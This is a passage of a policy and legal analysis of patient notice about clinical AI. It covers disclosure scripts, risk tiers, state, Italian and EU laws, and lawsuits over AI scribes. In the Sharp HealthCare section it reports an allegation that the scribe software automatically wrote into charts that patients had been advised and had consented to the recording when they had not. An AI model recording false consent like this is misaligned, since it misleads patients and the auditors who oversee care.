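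The list records what scholars had proposed by 2021, and nobody had asked patients which items they would use. Some seem much more useful than others. A patient who hears that the system misses some disease can watch for symptoms, and one who hears about the second opinion can ask for it. A lesson on machine learning seems unlikely to change what a patient does, and Hatherley's objections to warning patients about cyberattacks apply here too. The second opinion also has a drawback, because for this tool it means a direct referral to an eye specialist, and Ursin and colleagues acknowledge that such referrals would undermine the benefits of screening patients in primary care.

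*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* combines most of the useful items from both lists: the system's purpose, its role relative to the clinician, important limitations, alternatives, the possibility of error, human oversight and how the hospital handles data. It adds that a patient who declines AI should not receive worse care. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* explains why the clinician's role belongs on the list. If patients hear only that a hospital uses AI, they don't learn what it does in their own care or which decisions remain under human control, and they should be told both.

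Explaining all this could take longer than the appointment. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics*, propose a layered disclosure that would take 60 to 90 seconds. The clinician begins with one sentence saying that AI will assist and that a human remains responsible. A 30-second "AI Fact Label" then gives the tool's intended use, its main limitations and any group for which it performs differently, such as patients over 75. Patients who want more detail can follow a link. The clinician asks the patient to explain in their own words what the AI adds and what its limits are, and offers review by a human alone. The health record stores the patient's choice and the model version.

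Li and colleagues present no patient data, so their timing is an estimate, and even if it is right, patients may not absorb the layers. Their opening sentence, which says that AI will "assist your clinician", would also mislead patients if the tool were an autonomous system such as IDx-DR.

The items that patients most need are those they can use: what the tool does for them, who checks it, how it could be wrong about them, and what they can do instead. Data use belongs in the conversation when data leave the hospital or serve another purpose. Training methods and technical details can go behind the link. For autonomous retinal screening, a clinician at an imaginary clinic might say:

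> We'd like to photograph the back of your eyes and have a computer program check the pictures for damage from diabetes. No doctor will look at them before you get the result. Depending on the result, we'll either send you to an eye specialist or check you again in twelve months. The program can be wrong. Out of 100 people with damage that a specialist should see, it misses about 13. Out of 100 people without such damage, it sends about 9 to a specialist anyway. We'd like you to call us if your sight changes, even if today's result is good. The pictures go over the internet to the company that runs the program, and our contract lets it use them only for your test. If you'd rather see an eye specialist, we can refer you today, but you may have to wait for an appointment. Would you like to use the program?

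This takes about a minute to say. The error figures come from the 87.2 percent sensitivity and 90.7 percent specificity that Ursin and colleagues cite for IDx-DR. A clinic that has its own figures should use those instead, because diagnostic AI often performs 15 to 30 percent worse in everyday use than in testing, according to Li and colleagues. If the clinic knew that the program was less accurate for patients like this one, the clinician would have to say that too.

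A tool that patients can't refuse needs less. For the sepsis alert, a nurse could say:

> A computer program checks your record every 15 minutes for signs of a dangerous infection and alerts us if it finds any. It can miss an infection, so call us right away if you feel worse or your family thinks you look worse.

### Who grades the tools

Critics of tiers argue that the categories are vague and that hospitals grade themselves. Stanford Law School's commentary makes three main objections to the scheme of Mello, Char and Xu:

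- Its lowest tier depends on clinicians catching errors, but Mello, Char and Xu themselves acknowledge that overwork and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can prevent this.
- They worry that hospital patients already have too much information to absorb, yet they expect a daughter to find errors in a nursing summary.
- Many hospitals can't measure the risks they are supposed to grade. In a 2025 survey, only 8 percent of health care organizations were "very confident" that they could identify emerging AI risks, and little more than half had a formal process for approving AI before using it.

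The second objection is the weakest. The daughter may not recognize a wrong drug dose, but she would notice if a summary wrongly said her mother could walk without help. A patient who is too overwhelmed to read about thirty tools can still benefit from hearing about one.

The other two are harder to answer because each makes the other worse. A hospital that hasn't measured how often its nurses catch a tool's errors can assume that they do and put the tool in the lowest tier, which requires no work. Cohen and coauthors raise a similar concern about the Joint Commission's guidance. Many rural hospitals may lack the expertise and money for an independent bias audit, according to the Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care*.

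Vagueness alone isn't a good reason to reject tiers. The reasonable-patient standard is vague too, and courts have applied it for decades. But a court hears both sides and gives reasons in public, while a hospital committee can put a tool in the lowest tier without any patient learning that the tool exists.

One remedy is to require at least some disclosure in every case. Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, propose three tiers. The lowest is a written notice on a website or in general patient materials. The middle tier is assent, a simple yes or no like the one a patient gives before a nurse inserts a drip. The highest is full consent, with a discussion of risks and alternatives, for high-risk tools and for medium-risk tools that would be dangerous to refuse. For example, a patient with depression who turns down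 a chatbot shown to improve therapy may do worse, so the clinician should discuss the refusal as well as the tool.

Stein and colleagues based the scheme on interviews with 20 members of patient advisory councils in one hospital network. On a five-point scale, the members agreed that all patients should be told how AI is used in their care (4.48 on average) but were close to neutral on letting patients opt out (3.33). Nearly all were white and most had a university degree, so other patients may feel differently. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, 28 of 42 heart patients also considered it important to hear about every use of AI, though some were content not to hear about minor uses such as scheduling.

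A general notice would let patients ask about a tool that the hospital had graded too low. Mello, Char and Xu also want hospitals, as organizations, to be open about their AI use even where they don't tell individual patients, and to involve patients in governing it. Hospitals could go further by publishing each tool's tier with the evidence for it. They could also give notice of any tool whose remaining risk they haven't measured, so that they disclose more when they know less about the risk.

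Stein and colleagues still leave health systems to grade risk. The Stanford commentary would prefer independent intermediaries to evaluate tools for patients, but concedes that these don't yet exist in health care. The Joint Commission could check hospitals' grades through its planned certification, but a hospital that grades carelessly could choose not to apply.

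## The view that the law should fix the notice

Legislatures can decide which uses of AI all clinics must tell patients about, instead of leaving hospitals to grade the tools themselves. Several have begun to do so. *13 state healthcare AI laws to know* (Diaz, 2026) covers US state laws on matters including patient consent and bias. Italy has a national rule, and the European Union's AI Act adds further duties. These laws differ widely in scope, and some omit the AI tools that affect care most.

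### Why legislators want a rule

The case for a statute starts with two weaknesses of consent law. Patients can't ask about software they don't know exists, and case law develops slowly because a court can rule only when an injured patient sues. A legislature can require notice before anyone is hurt and have a regulator enforce it, so nobody has to prove that the lack of notice changed a patient's choice.

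California legislators added an argument about safety. *AB 3030 (Calderon)* (2024), a staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of the bill that became the state's notice law, warns that generative AI can state falsehoods convincingly. Its example is an AI assistant that tells an elderly patient to swallow thirty Tylenol tablets. Patients who know that AI wrote a message can treat it with "an appropriate degree of skepticism". The bill's author, Assemblymember Lisa Calderon, emphasized trust between patients and their providers.

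Writing to a Senate committee for the state's hospital and medical associations, Farouk and Soares (2024) accepted that patients want to know whether messages "really came from those providers". The associations took a neutral position on the bill only after Calderon amended it to exempt messages that a clinician reviews.

Texas legislators had broader concerns. According to a Texas Senate analysis, witnesses had warned committees that unchecked AI could compromise privacy, perpetuate bias and make harmful mistakes about consumers. The resulting law regulates AI in general and covers notice to patients in one subsection, whose wording has caused problems.

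### California: messages written by AI

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) took effect in January 2025. It applies to hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken communications about a patient's health. Messages about appointments, bills and other clerical matters are outside it. Each communication must include clear instructions for reaching a human and a disclaimer that generative AI produced it. The disclaimer's place depends on the medium:

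- in a letter or email, prominently at the beginning;
- in an online chat, on display throughout;
- in a phone call or other audio, aloud at the start and the end;
- in a video, on display throughout.

These requirements do not apply if a licensed or certified health care provider has read and reviewed the communication. The committee's April 2024 draft had no such exemption and would have required a reviewed message to carry a label saying that AI generated it and a human reviewed it. The June amendments, listed in the Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2024), added the exemption. The board supported the bill.

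The man with pneumonia might ask through the portal whether he can stop his tablets early. If the clinic's software answers him by itself, the reply must open with the disclaimer and explain how to reach a person. If his doctor reads the same text and sends it, the exemption lets the clinic leave both out. UC San Diego Health labels its reviewed messages too, so it does more than the law requires.

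Hospitals and clinics that break the rule face civil penalties of up to $25,000 per violation and may lose permits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (2024). Doctors answer to the state's medical boards. An early draft would have protected providers from licensing discipline for leaving out the disclaimer, but the committee objected that this would encourage hospitals to adopt AI at the expense of patient safety.

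AB 3030 doesn't cover AI that helps a doctor make a diagnosis. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) confirms that the state's Medical Practice Act doesn't require doctors to tell patients when they use AI, although privacy laws may apply when a doctor records a visit. The consent law that Cohen analyzed therefore mostly determines whether a California doctor who relies on diagnostic software must tell patients about it.

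### Texas: diagnosis, and perhaps everything else

The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1188*, in force since September 2025, mostly concerns electronic health records, but one section allows practitioners to use AI "for diagnostic purposes", including to recommend a diagnosis or treatment based on a patient's record. Practitioners must stay within the scope of their license, review all records created with AI according to the Texas Medical Board's standards, and disclose their use of AI to patients. They must disclose it even when they have reviewed the records, whereas in California review removes the need for notice.

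SB 1188 doesn't specify how doctors should tell patients they use AI, as Pierce (2025) notes in *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws*, an article for the Texas Medical Association. The law also sets no deadline and doesn't define artificial intelligence. It requires practitioners to disclose "the practitioner's use of that technology to the practitioner's patients", and a doctor could argue that one general statement to everyone is enough. It's also unclear who should tell patients in a hospital, where the radiologist uses the software but may never meet them.

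The law is more specific about penalties, which can reach $5,000 for a negligent violation, $25,000 for a knowing one, and $250,000 for one that involves knowingly using health information for financial gain. Licensing agencies can discipline a provider after three violations. The law also directs state agencies to adopt rules where necessary, and those rules could still fill some of the gaps.

A second law, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, or HB 149, took effect in January 2026. Under subsection (b) of its disclosure section, a government agency that offers an AI system intended to interact with consumers must tell each of them that they are interacting with AI. Under subsection (f), if AI "is used in relation to health care service or treatment", the provider must give the patient or the patient's representative "the disclosure under Subsection (b)". The provider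 must do so by the date of the first service or, in an emergency, as soon as reasonably possible.

The duty in subsection (f) begins when a provider uses AI in relation to care, but the required disclosure is that the person is interacting with AI. Lawyers and medical groups have resolved this mismatch in opposite ways.

Pierce gives the narrow reading, in which the duty covers only AI that the patient deals with directly, such as a chatbot. Reed Smith, a law firm, calls the wording "clunky" but expects the Texas authorities to require notice that consumers are interacting with AI.

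On the broad reading, the Texas law also covers AI that the patient doesn't see. Arnall Golden Gregory's *Texas Requires Providers to Make Disclosures to Patients* says the law could affect "virtually any AI system" used in connection with care. Hendershot Cowart's *New Texas Laws Require AI Disclosure in Healthcare* specifically includes diagnostic tools and treatment planning, and Holland & Knight (2025) also applies the duty to AI used in diagnosis or treatment. The Texas Academy of Family Physicians' *New Texas laws require health care providers to disclose AI use* simply tells doctors that they must disclose the use of AI.

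Each side has a good textual argument. The narrow reading takes the reference to subsection (b) literally. A patient whose scan was processed by software did not interact with that software, so a notice saying he did would be false. This reading also gives subsection (f) a sensible purpose, which is to extend the chatbot rule from government agencies to private clinics.

The broad reading relies on the words "in relation to", which would be an odd way to describe a conversation with a chatbot. It also fits the emergency provision better. An unconscious patient can't chat with software, but a hospital may well use AI to treat him and tell him or his family afterward. The act also requires courts to construe it broadly to promote its purposes, which include transparency about the risks of AI.

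The bill's history slightly favors the broad reading. As introduced, the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* let providers make the health disclosure through "entry waiver forms". A later version, which the legislature's *Bill Analysis* describes, let them include it in forms that patients sign at the start of service. An intake form is a much more natural place for a general notice about AI in a patient's care than for announcing a chatbot. But legislators removed that wording before they passed the bill, so the evidence is weak.

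A cautious clinic will follow the broad reading, because compliance is easy. The notice must be clear, conspicuous, in plain language and free of "dark patterns" (designs that manipulate the reader), but it can be a link to a web page. The dispute matters less for diagnostic tools, since SB 1188 already requires doctors to disclose those. It matters most for tools that neither diagnose nor interact with patients, such as software that drafts visit notes or predicts when a bed will be free.

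Patients can't sue under HB 149. They can complain to the attorney general, who must give the provider 60 days to fix a violation before going to court. Penalties are $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the provider could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't. Licensing agencies can add sanctions, including loss of a license, but only if the provider is found to have violated the law and the attorney general recommends sanctions.

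### Utah: software that holds a conversation

Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act took effect in May 2024, and legislators narrowed it in 2025 through SB 226. According to Reed Smith, it now covers only generative AI designed to simulate human conversation. Doctors and other licensed professionals must disclose such AI in advance when an interaction is high-risk, such as one that involves health data and that a person might rely on for a medical decision. In other consumer transactions, a business has to disclose the AI only if someone clearly and unambiguously asks. A business is safe from penalties if the AI identifies itself at the start of the interaction and throughout.

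A duty to disclose AI use only when the patient asks seems to repeat the problem that legislators hoped to solve. This matters less in a chat, where the patient can at least see something that might make him suspicious.

A separate Utah law, HB 452, covers mental health chatbots. They must disclose that they are AI before a person first uses them, again after a gap of seven days, and whenever the person asks. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $2,500 per violation and publish a list of chatbots that don't comply. (Other states regulate AI notes and recorded therapy sessions, often by requiring consent.)

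### Italy and the European Union

Italy has the broadest rule and one of the shortest. Article 7 of Law 132/2025, in force since October 2025, gives patients a right to be informed about the use of AI in their care. It also reserves medical decisions to doctors, so the right includes decision support. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* treats disclosure as mandatory whenever AI is used in a patient's care. But Article 7 doesn't specify what patients must be told, when, or by whom, and it sets no penalty for failing to tell them.

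The EU's AI Act is much longer but gives most patients less. Three of its articles are relevant:

- **Article 50** requires developers to design AI that interacts directly with people so that they know it is AI, unless this is obvious. Texas requires the notice even when it is obvious.
- **Article 26** sets duties for organizations that use high-risk AI. Hospitals must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep its logs for at least six months. For some high-risk systems they must also tell people that they are subject to the system's use.
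- **Article 86** gives a person a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision, and of the decision's main elements, if it significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful.

The notice in Article 26 and the explanation in Article 86 apply only to systems listed in Annex III, such as those that triage emergency patients. Most diagnostic software counts as high-risk because it is a medical device that needs outside certification, not because it is on that list. Hospitals that use it must therefore follow Article 26's rules on oversight and logs, but they don't have to tell patients about it under that article or explain its role under Article 86.

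Lawmakers have also postponed much of this. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes the amending regulation, which entered into force on July 27, 2026. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, it moves most duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. The deadline for AI in medical devices is August 2, 2028. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the delay doesn't affect developers of AI that interacts directly with people, so Article 50's notice has applied since August 2, 2026.

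It is less clear whether Article 86 applies yet. White & Case describes a delay to duties in Chapter III of the act, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so patients might already be able to use it. But the right covers only systems classified as high-risk, and the classification rules are in Chapter III. A hospital could argue that no system qualifies before December 2027.

### The laws side by side

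| Law | AI covered | Who must tell | When | Form | Does human review exempt? | Can the patient refuse the AI? | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 3030 | Generative AI messages about a patient's health | Hospital, clinic or doctor's office | With each message | Disclaimer placed by medium; route to a human | Yes | No, but the patient can contact a human | Facility regulators; medical boards |
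| Texas SB 1188 | AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations | Practitioner | Not specified | Not specified | No; review is a separate duty | No such right | Attorney general; licensing agencies |
| Texas HB 149 | Disputed: any AI used in care, or only AI the patient interacts with | Provider | By the first date of service; later in emergencies | Clear, plain language; link allowed | No | No such right | Attorney general; licensing agencies on recommendation |
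| Utah SB 226 | Generative AI that simulates conversation | Licensed professional or business | In advance if high-risk; otherwise when asked | AI may identify itself | No stated exemption | No such right | State authorities |
| Utah HB 452 | Mental health chatbots | Chatbot's operator | Before first use, after seven days' absence, when asked | Clear and conspicuous | No stated exemption | No such right | Attorney general |
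| Italy, Article 7 | AI used in care | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | No | No such right | No specific penalty |
| EU, Article 50 | AI that interacts directly with people | Developer, through design | By the first interaction | Clear and distinguishable | No stated exemption | No such right | National authorities |
| EU, Article 26 | Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people | Organization using the system | From December 2027 | Not specified | No | No such right | National authorities |
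| EU, Article 86 | Significant decisions based on Annex III systems | Organization using the system | On request; start date uncertain | Clear and meaningful explanation | No | No, explanation only | National authorities |

### One chest X-ray under each law

When the man with pneumonia arrived at the emergency department, software marked an area of his chest X-ray before a radiologist read it. Whether anyone has to tell him depends on where the hospital is.

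In California, nobody has to tell the patient about the software. It sent him no message, so AB 3030 doesn't apply. If generative AI also drafted the report that he later reads in the portal, the radiologist's review exempts it. The hospital would have to give him a disclaimer only if it used generative AI to explain the result to him and no clinician checked the text.

In Texas, SB 1188 requires disclosure because the radiologist used AI for a diagnostic purpose, even though she also read the images carefully herself. If HB 149 also applies, the hospital must notify the patient by the date of his first treatment or, in an emergency, as soon as it reasonably can. Under the narrow reading, HB 149 doesn't apply because he never interacted with the software.

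Utah's laws don't apply, because the patient had no conversation with an AI. In Italy he has a right to know that AI was used. Elsewhere in the EU, the AI Act gives him no such right, even after 2028, if the X-ray software is an ordinary medical device outside Annex III. If a system ranked the emergency patients themselves, the hospital would have to tell him about it from December 2027, and he could ask for an explanation if the ranking left him waiting while he got worse.

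Only Texas and Italy clearly require anyone to tell a patient about software that may have influenced his diagnosis. The California and Utah laws and Article 50 mainly cover messages and conversations. Such laws are easier to write and obey, but they leave out tools patients can't see.

### Enforcement, new bills and federal pressure

These notice rules have produced little visible enforcement. AI Law Wiki's *California AB 3030* (2026), a volunteer-style reference page and so weak evidence, identified no major lawsuit over the law as of May 2026. No public penalty under the Texas notice rules is known either. That could mean hospitals comply, but violations are also hard to detect. HB 149 relies on consumer complaints to start an investigation, and patients who never learned that AI was used would not know to complain.

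California's 2026 legislative session added rules about AI in care but no new requirement to notify patients. Governor Gavin Newsom signed two of the four main bills and vetoed the others, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026). Both laws take effect in January 2027. Reed Smith's *New California Laws Regulate AI Use in Health Care* explains what they require.

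AB 1979 requires hospitals and clinics to take reasonable steps to let clinicians keep their independent judgment when AI informs care. It also bars them from using AI alone to perform a clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals. This ban might restrict some autonomous AI that other places would allow with a notice.

SB 503 requires developers and hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce bias in decision support. Developers must also give hospitals summaries of known bias risks and of the training data, including how well the data represent different groups where that information exists. Reed Smith says developers have generally been unwilling to provide this. SB 503 may therefore contribute more than AB 3030 to the content of a good notice, particularly now that the federal health department has dropped its own requirement.

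Of the vetoed bills, AB 2575 would have protected clinicians who override AI. An earlier version also required disclosure about AI tools, but to health workers, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. SB 903 would have banned psychotherapy through companion chatbots and required professionals to review some uses of AI in mental health care (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*).

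The opposition to these bills suggests that hospitals and companies mind a limit on what they may do with AI much more than a duty to mention it. The Medical Board of California found no opposition to AB 3030, the notice bill, in August 2024. Two years later it listed more than thirty opponents of AB 1979, which would limit the use of AI. They included the California Hospital Association, Kaiser Permanente and the records company Epic, although many of the thirty would have dropped their opposition if legislators had amended the bill.

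Federal law could override all of the state rules, which is known as pre-emption. When Governor Greg Abbott signed the Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (2025) that June, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, and states that ignored it would lose federal funds. Abbott wrote that if the ban passed, state agencies should do what was needed to protect the funding. The following month, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the budget bill. In December 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

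An executive order can't repeal a state law, and California has kept legislating. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes a "growing tension" in American AI governance. The bill summary in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026) still listed AB 3030's disclaimer as existing law in September 2026. If Congress did ban state AI laws, ordinary malpractice and consent laws would probably survive because they don't single out AI, but patients would again have to wait for the courts.

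### Objections and replies

Doctors can reasonably complain that they don't know what some of these laws cover. HB 149 defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions or recommendations. A broad reading might include the automatic ECG readings that doctors have used for decades without telling patients. SB 1188 doesn't define AI. Doctors risk a penalty if they wrongly decide that a tool isn't covered, so they may disclose every tool they use to be safe.

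Supporters can answer that HB 149 gives Texas providers 60 days to correct a mistake, and that agencies can write clearer rules under SB 1188. They can also point to AB 3030, whose scope is fairly clear, though partly because it covers so little. A better answer is that Texas's ambiguity comes from poor drafting, and legislators could fix it by adding a sentence that states whether subsection (f) applies to AI that the patient never sees.

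Another objection is that a uniform rule leads hospitals to write uniform notices to protect themselves. The Texas Medical Liability Trust's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules* offers doctors a sample form covering several tools at once. The form says that the practice uses "certain artificial intelligence (AI) tools" to work efficiently and improve its services, and asks the patient to consent to them. The man with pneumonia could sign it without learning that software would read his X-ray. The Texas laws require only disclosure, so the request for consent makes the form look more like the waiver that Hatherley feared.

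The same trust has a separate sample for AI that helps interpret images, so practices can give a more specific notice if they want to. Supporters can add that patients who get even a general notice learn there is something to ask about. That reply has some force, but it means patients must still ask how AI was used. The blanket notice results from how Texas wrote its laws, and a legislature could instead attach the notice to the particular use of AI, as California does with messages. For an X-ray, a line in the radiology report could state that software analyzed the image and a radiologist read it.

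Ploug and Holm would object that none of these laws lets a patient refuse AI. California's comes closest by giving patients a way to reach a human, but that human may also rely on AI. In Texas, a patient learns that his doctor uses diagnostic software but gains no right to a diagnosis without it.

Supporters reply that notice lets patients use the choices they already have, such as asking for a second reading or going to another clinic. They also share Hatherley's objection that a general right to refuse would force hospitals to maintain a parallel service without AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* proposes that clinicians respect a refusal when a clinically reasonable alternative exists, a compromise that a statute could adopt. A patient could then decline autonomous eye screening and see a specialist, but couldn't require a hospital to switch off its sepsis alert.

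## Whether an AI note-taker needs the patient's consent

An AI scribe writes its note from a recording of the visit, and several US states make it illegal to record a private conversation unless everyone in it agrees. The man with pneumonia would probably have no claim against a hospital that didn't mention the software that marked his X-ray. But if a California doctor recorded his follow-up visit without his agreement, he might be able to claim $5,000, even if the note was accurate and his care was good. Patients have sued several health systems on this basis.

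### From microphone to signed note

At the follow-up visit, the doctor starts an app on a phone or tablet and puts the device on the desk. The microphone picks up everyone in the room, including the daughter who drove the man there. The app typically sends the audio to its maker, whose software turns the speech into text. These programs can tell voices apart and leave some details out, according to Gulf Today's *At some doctors offices AI is listening in exam room* (2025). A language model then drafts a note, which the doctor corrects and signs. Primary care practices, hospital outpatient departments and specialist clinics use products such as Heidi Health and Nuance DAX, according to *Patient Attitudes Towards Ambient Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Consultations*.

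The company and its contract with the hospital determine how long the audio is kept and who can listen to it. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) quote a New York doctor who had asked where the data went. The product team said it would keep the data for up to a year and study the transcripts to improve the technology, and the doctor was not comfortable with this. Many of the clinicians in that study didn't know how the company stored or secured the data, so they could not have told a patient who asked.

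A recording captures everything said during a visit, including passing remarks about drinking or a marriage that the doctor might not have thought worth writing down. The law firm Foley points out in *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* that these tools create new records, which can resurface in audits, investigations and lawsuits. This problem exists even if the software doesn't influence treatment, and a tape recorder would raise much the same one.

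Some scribes may also influence treatment. McDermott's *All about AI scribes FAQs for health systems and providers* notes that a few prompt the clinician during the visit or support clinical decisions. Patients seem to distinguish between these uses and note-taking. In the study by Lawrence and colleagues, 63 percent were comfortable with a scribe that wrote routine notes, 43 percent with one that helped reason about treatment, and 30 percent with one that helped with diagnosis. Consent to note-taking shouldn't count as consent to help with treatment or diagnosis.

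### One-party and all-party consent

Federal law and most states, including New York, allow a person to record a conversation if one participant agrees, and the doctor can be that participant. CHCANYS's *Summary of Research Related to Use of Ambient Intelligence Tools* (2026) found no New York law specific to AI scribes, only a general eavesdropping law that makes recording a crime when no party consents. A New York doctor can therefore record a visit without the patient's knowledge and not break that law.

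Other states have all-party consent laws, which require everyone in a conversation to agree to its being recorded. There were 11 such states as of 2026, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ambient AI lawsuit highlights importance of patient consent*. Other counts differ slightly, partly because some states have different rules for phone calls and in-person conversations. Oregon is stricter about in-person conversations, and Nevada about calls. California and Pennsylvania are all-party states.

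Where the law requires all-party consent, a daughter who joins her father's visit must also agree to be recorded. The AI scribe records her if she describes his symptoms or mentions her own asthma, and his signature on a form doesn't give her permission. In a video visit, a New York doctor who records a patient in California may have to follow California's all-party rule.

A hospital's privacy contract with the scribe company also doesn't settle whether the patient must consent. HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, lets a hospital share patient information with a contractor that signs a business associate agreement. CTRC's *Ambient Listening AI Scribe Consent Guide For California Physicians* (2026), from the state's telehealth resource center, calls such an agreement critical but says it is unrelated to consent. The agreement governs what the company may do with the recording, so it doesn't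 give the doctor permission to record.

### The case against Sharp HealthCare

Jose Saucedo had an appointment at a Sharp Rees-Stealy clinic in San Diego in July 2025. He learned only from reading his medical notes that the clinic had recorded it, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Patient sues Sharp HealthCare over ambient AI use*. He filed *Saucedo v. Sharp HealthCare*, a proposed class action on behalf of other patients, in a California state court in late November.

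In *Lawsuit claims Sharp HealthCare secretly recorded exam room conversations without patient consent*, de Marco reports the most serious allegation, which is that the scribe, made by the company Abridge, automatically added statements to the notes that patients "were advised" of the recording and "consented". Saucedo, who makes the claim, says nobody asked him. If he is right, the software produced false evidence of consent, and a hospital that audited its charts would have found consent documented.

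Saucedo also alleges that the audio went to Abridge's servers, where employees could review it. He says that when he contacted Sharp, the clinic apologized, acknowledged the recording and told him the company might keep the file for about a month. Farley and Saladrigas (2026), in *Recent GenAI Class Actions Build on Early Successes and Break New Ground*, list the legal claims as breaches of California's recording and medical confidentiality laws, intrusion, and emotional distress. They also mention *Stewart v. Kurien*, another California case alleging false statements of consent in notes.

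Saucedo estimates that Sharp may have recorded more than 100,000 patients. According to a news story carried by ArcaMax, Saucedo notes in the suit that state law allows damages of $5,000 per violation. One violation for each of 100,000 patients would come to $500 million, although a court would first have to let Saucedo represent them and then find that Sharp broke the law. Sharp has said it can't comment on pending litigation.

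### The case against Sutter Health and MemorialCare

Three patients filed *Washington v. Sutter Health* in federal court in northern California on April 8, 2026. They are suing two health systems, Sutter and MemorialCare, which both used Abridge. Potter Handy's *Class Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026), written by the patients' law firm, makes five claims:

- The health systems recorded confidential conversations without everyone's consent, which California's Invasion of Privacy Act forbids. The act allows $5,000 per violation or three times the actual damages, whichever is greater.
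- They disclosed medical information to Abridge without the written authorization that California's Confidentiality of Medical Information Act requires. Patients can recover $1,000 under this act for a negligent release without showing any harm.
- They intercepted conversations in breach of the federal Wiretap Act.
- They intruded on the patients' privacy.
- They broke the state's unfair competition law.

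The patients are not seeking class-wide compensation for physical injuries. Cohen expected many lawsuits over undisclosed AI advice to fail because patients could not prove harm and causation. A patient suing over a recording doesn't have to prove either, which probably explains why there has been a series of lawsuits over AI scribes but not over diagnostic AI.

The complaint alleges that neither system had a standard procedure or script for obtaining consent, or a reliable light or sound to show that the app was recording. It describes the three patients' visits only in general terms, and it makes many of its claims about what Abridge does with the audio "upon information and belief", meaning that the patients believe them but have not yet proved them. Saucedo's account is more specific because he can point to an entry in his chart and to what he says the clinic told him.

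EMARKETER's *Health systems hit with lawsuits over AI-recorded visits without consent* reports that Abridge offers clinicians a script for obtaining consent. The script helps Abridge more than it helps the hospitals, because it suggests that the company expected them to ask for consent.

### How hospitals might defend themselves

Sutter says it carefully evaluates its technology and follows applicable laws, while MemorialCare declined to comment, according to Developments Today's *A fast-growing clinical AI tool faces a legal test*. Neither response explains how the patients supposedly agreed. Sutter and MemorialCare may have several legal defenses.

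A hospital could argue that patients knew about the recording. California's recording law doesn't protect a conversation if the people in it could reasonably expect someone to record it. Prominent signs or a clear message before the visit might therefore be enough, even without spoken consent. This defense depends on what each clinic told its patients, which the courts have not yet examined.

A hospital could also argue that Abridge is only a tool, like a dictation machine, and not an outsider listening in. A federal court in San Diego rejected a similar argument in November 2025 in *Valencia v. Invoca*, a case about software that analyzed customers' phone calls, though it was deciding only whether the case could continue. Farley and Saladrigas explain that the court thought it was enough that the company could use the conversations for its own purposes, while other courts have required actual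 use. Even if a hospital won this argument, the doctor would still have recorded a private conversation, which California forbids without everyone's consent, wherever the audio goes.

The "tool" argument is more useful against the confidentiality claim, because California lets a health care provider share medical information with a company that processes data or does other administrative work for it. Turning speech into a note seems to fit that exception, but using the same speech to improve a commercial product fits much less well. The outcome may therefore depend heavily on what Abridge did with the recordings.

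The federal claim looks weakest. The Wiretap Act generally requires only one party's consent, and the doctor who started the app presumably gave it. The main exception is for people who record to commit a crime or another wrong. In *Lisota v. Heartland Dental*, decided in January 2026, a court in Illinois dismissed a federal claim over AI that transcribed calls to dental clinics, because transcription was part of the phone company's ordinary business. That reasoning may not help a scribe company, which doesn't carry the conversation between doctor and patient.

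No ruling in the Sharp or Sutter case is publicly known, so the accounts of missing consent and false chart entries remain allegations. EMARKETER described the Sharp case as still open in April 2026.

New lawsuits have followed elsewhere. *Wiretapping class action targets AI in the doctor's office* (O'Brien, 2026) reports one filed under Pennsylvania's wiretapping law. In Ohio, a parent has sued Dayton Children's Hospital over the use of Abridge during children's care, including mental health visits. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin) reports the parent's claims that nobody mentioned the recording and that Abridge used families' conversations to improve its products. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. Ohio requires only one party's consent to a recording, so the case may depend on what happened to the audio afterward.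 A parent could be happy for a doctor to have help with notes and still object to a company using a child's therapy conversations to improve its products.

### Can the patient have the recording?

In March 2026, an AI scribe recorded Gail Renee Raphael's video appointment with her primary care doctor. She later asked for the recording, and the clinic's refusal led to a court case, described in Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?*. A Washington State judge ruled that patients have no right to these recordings. According to the American Medical Association's *Patients don't have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*, the judge considered the audio administrative, much like a doctor's handwritten notes, and the decision is one of the first of its kind in the country.

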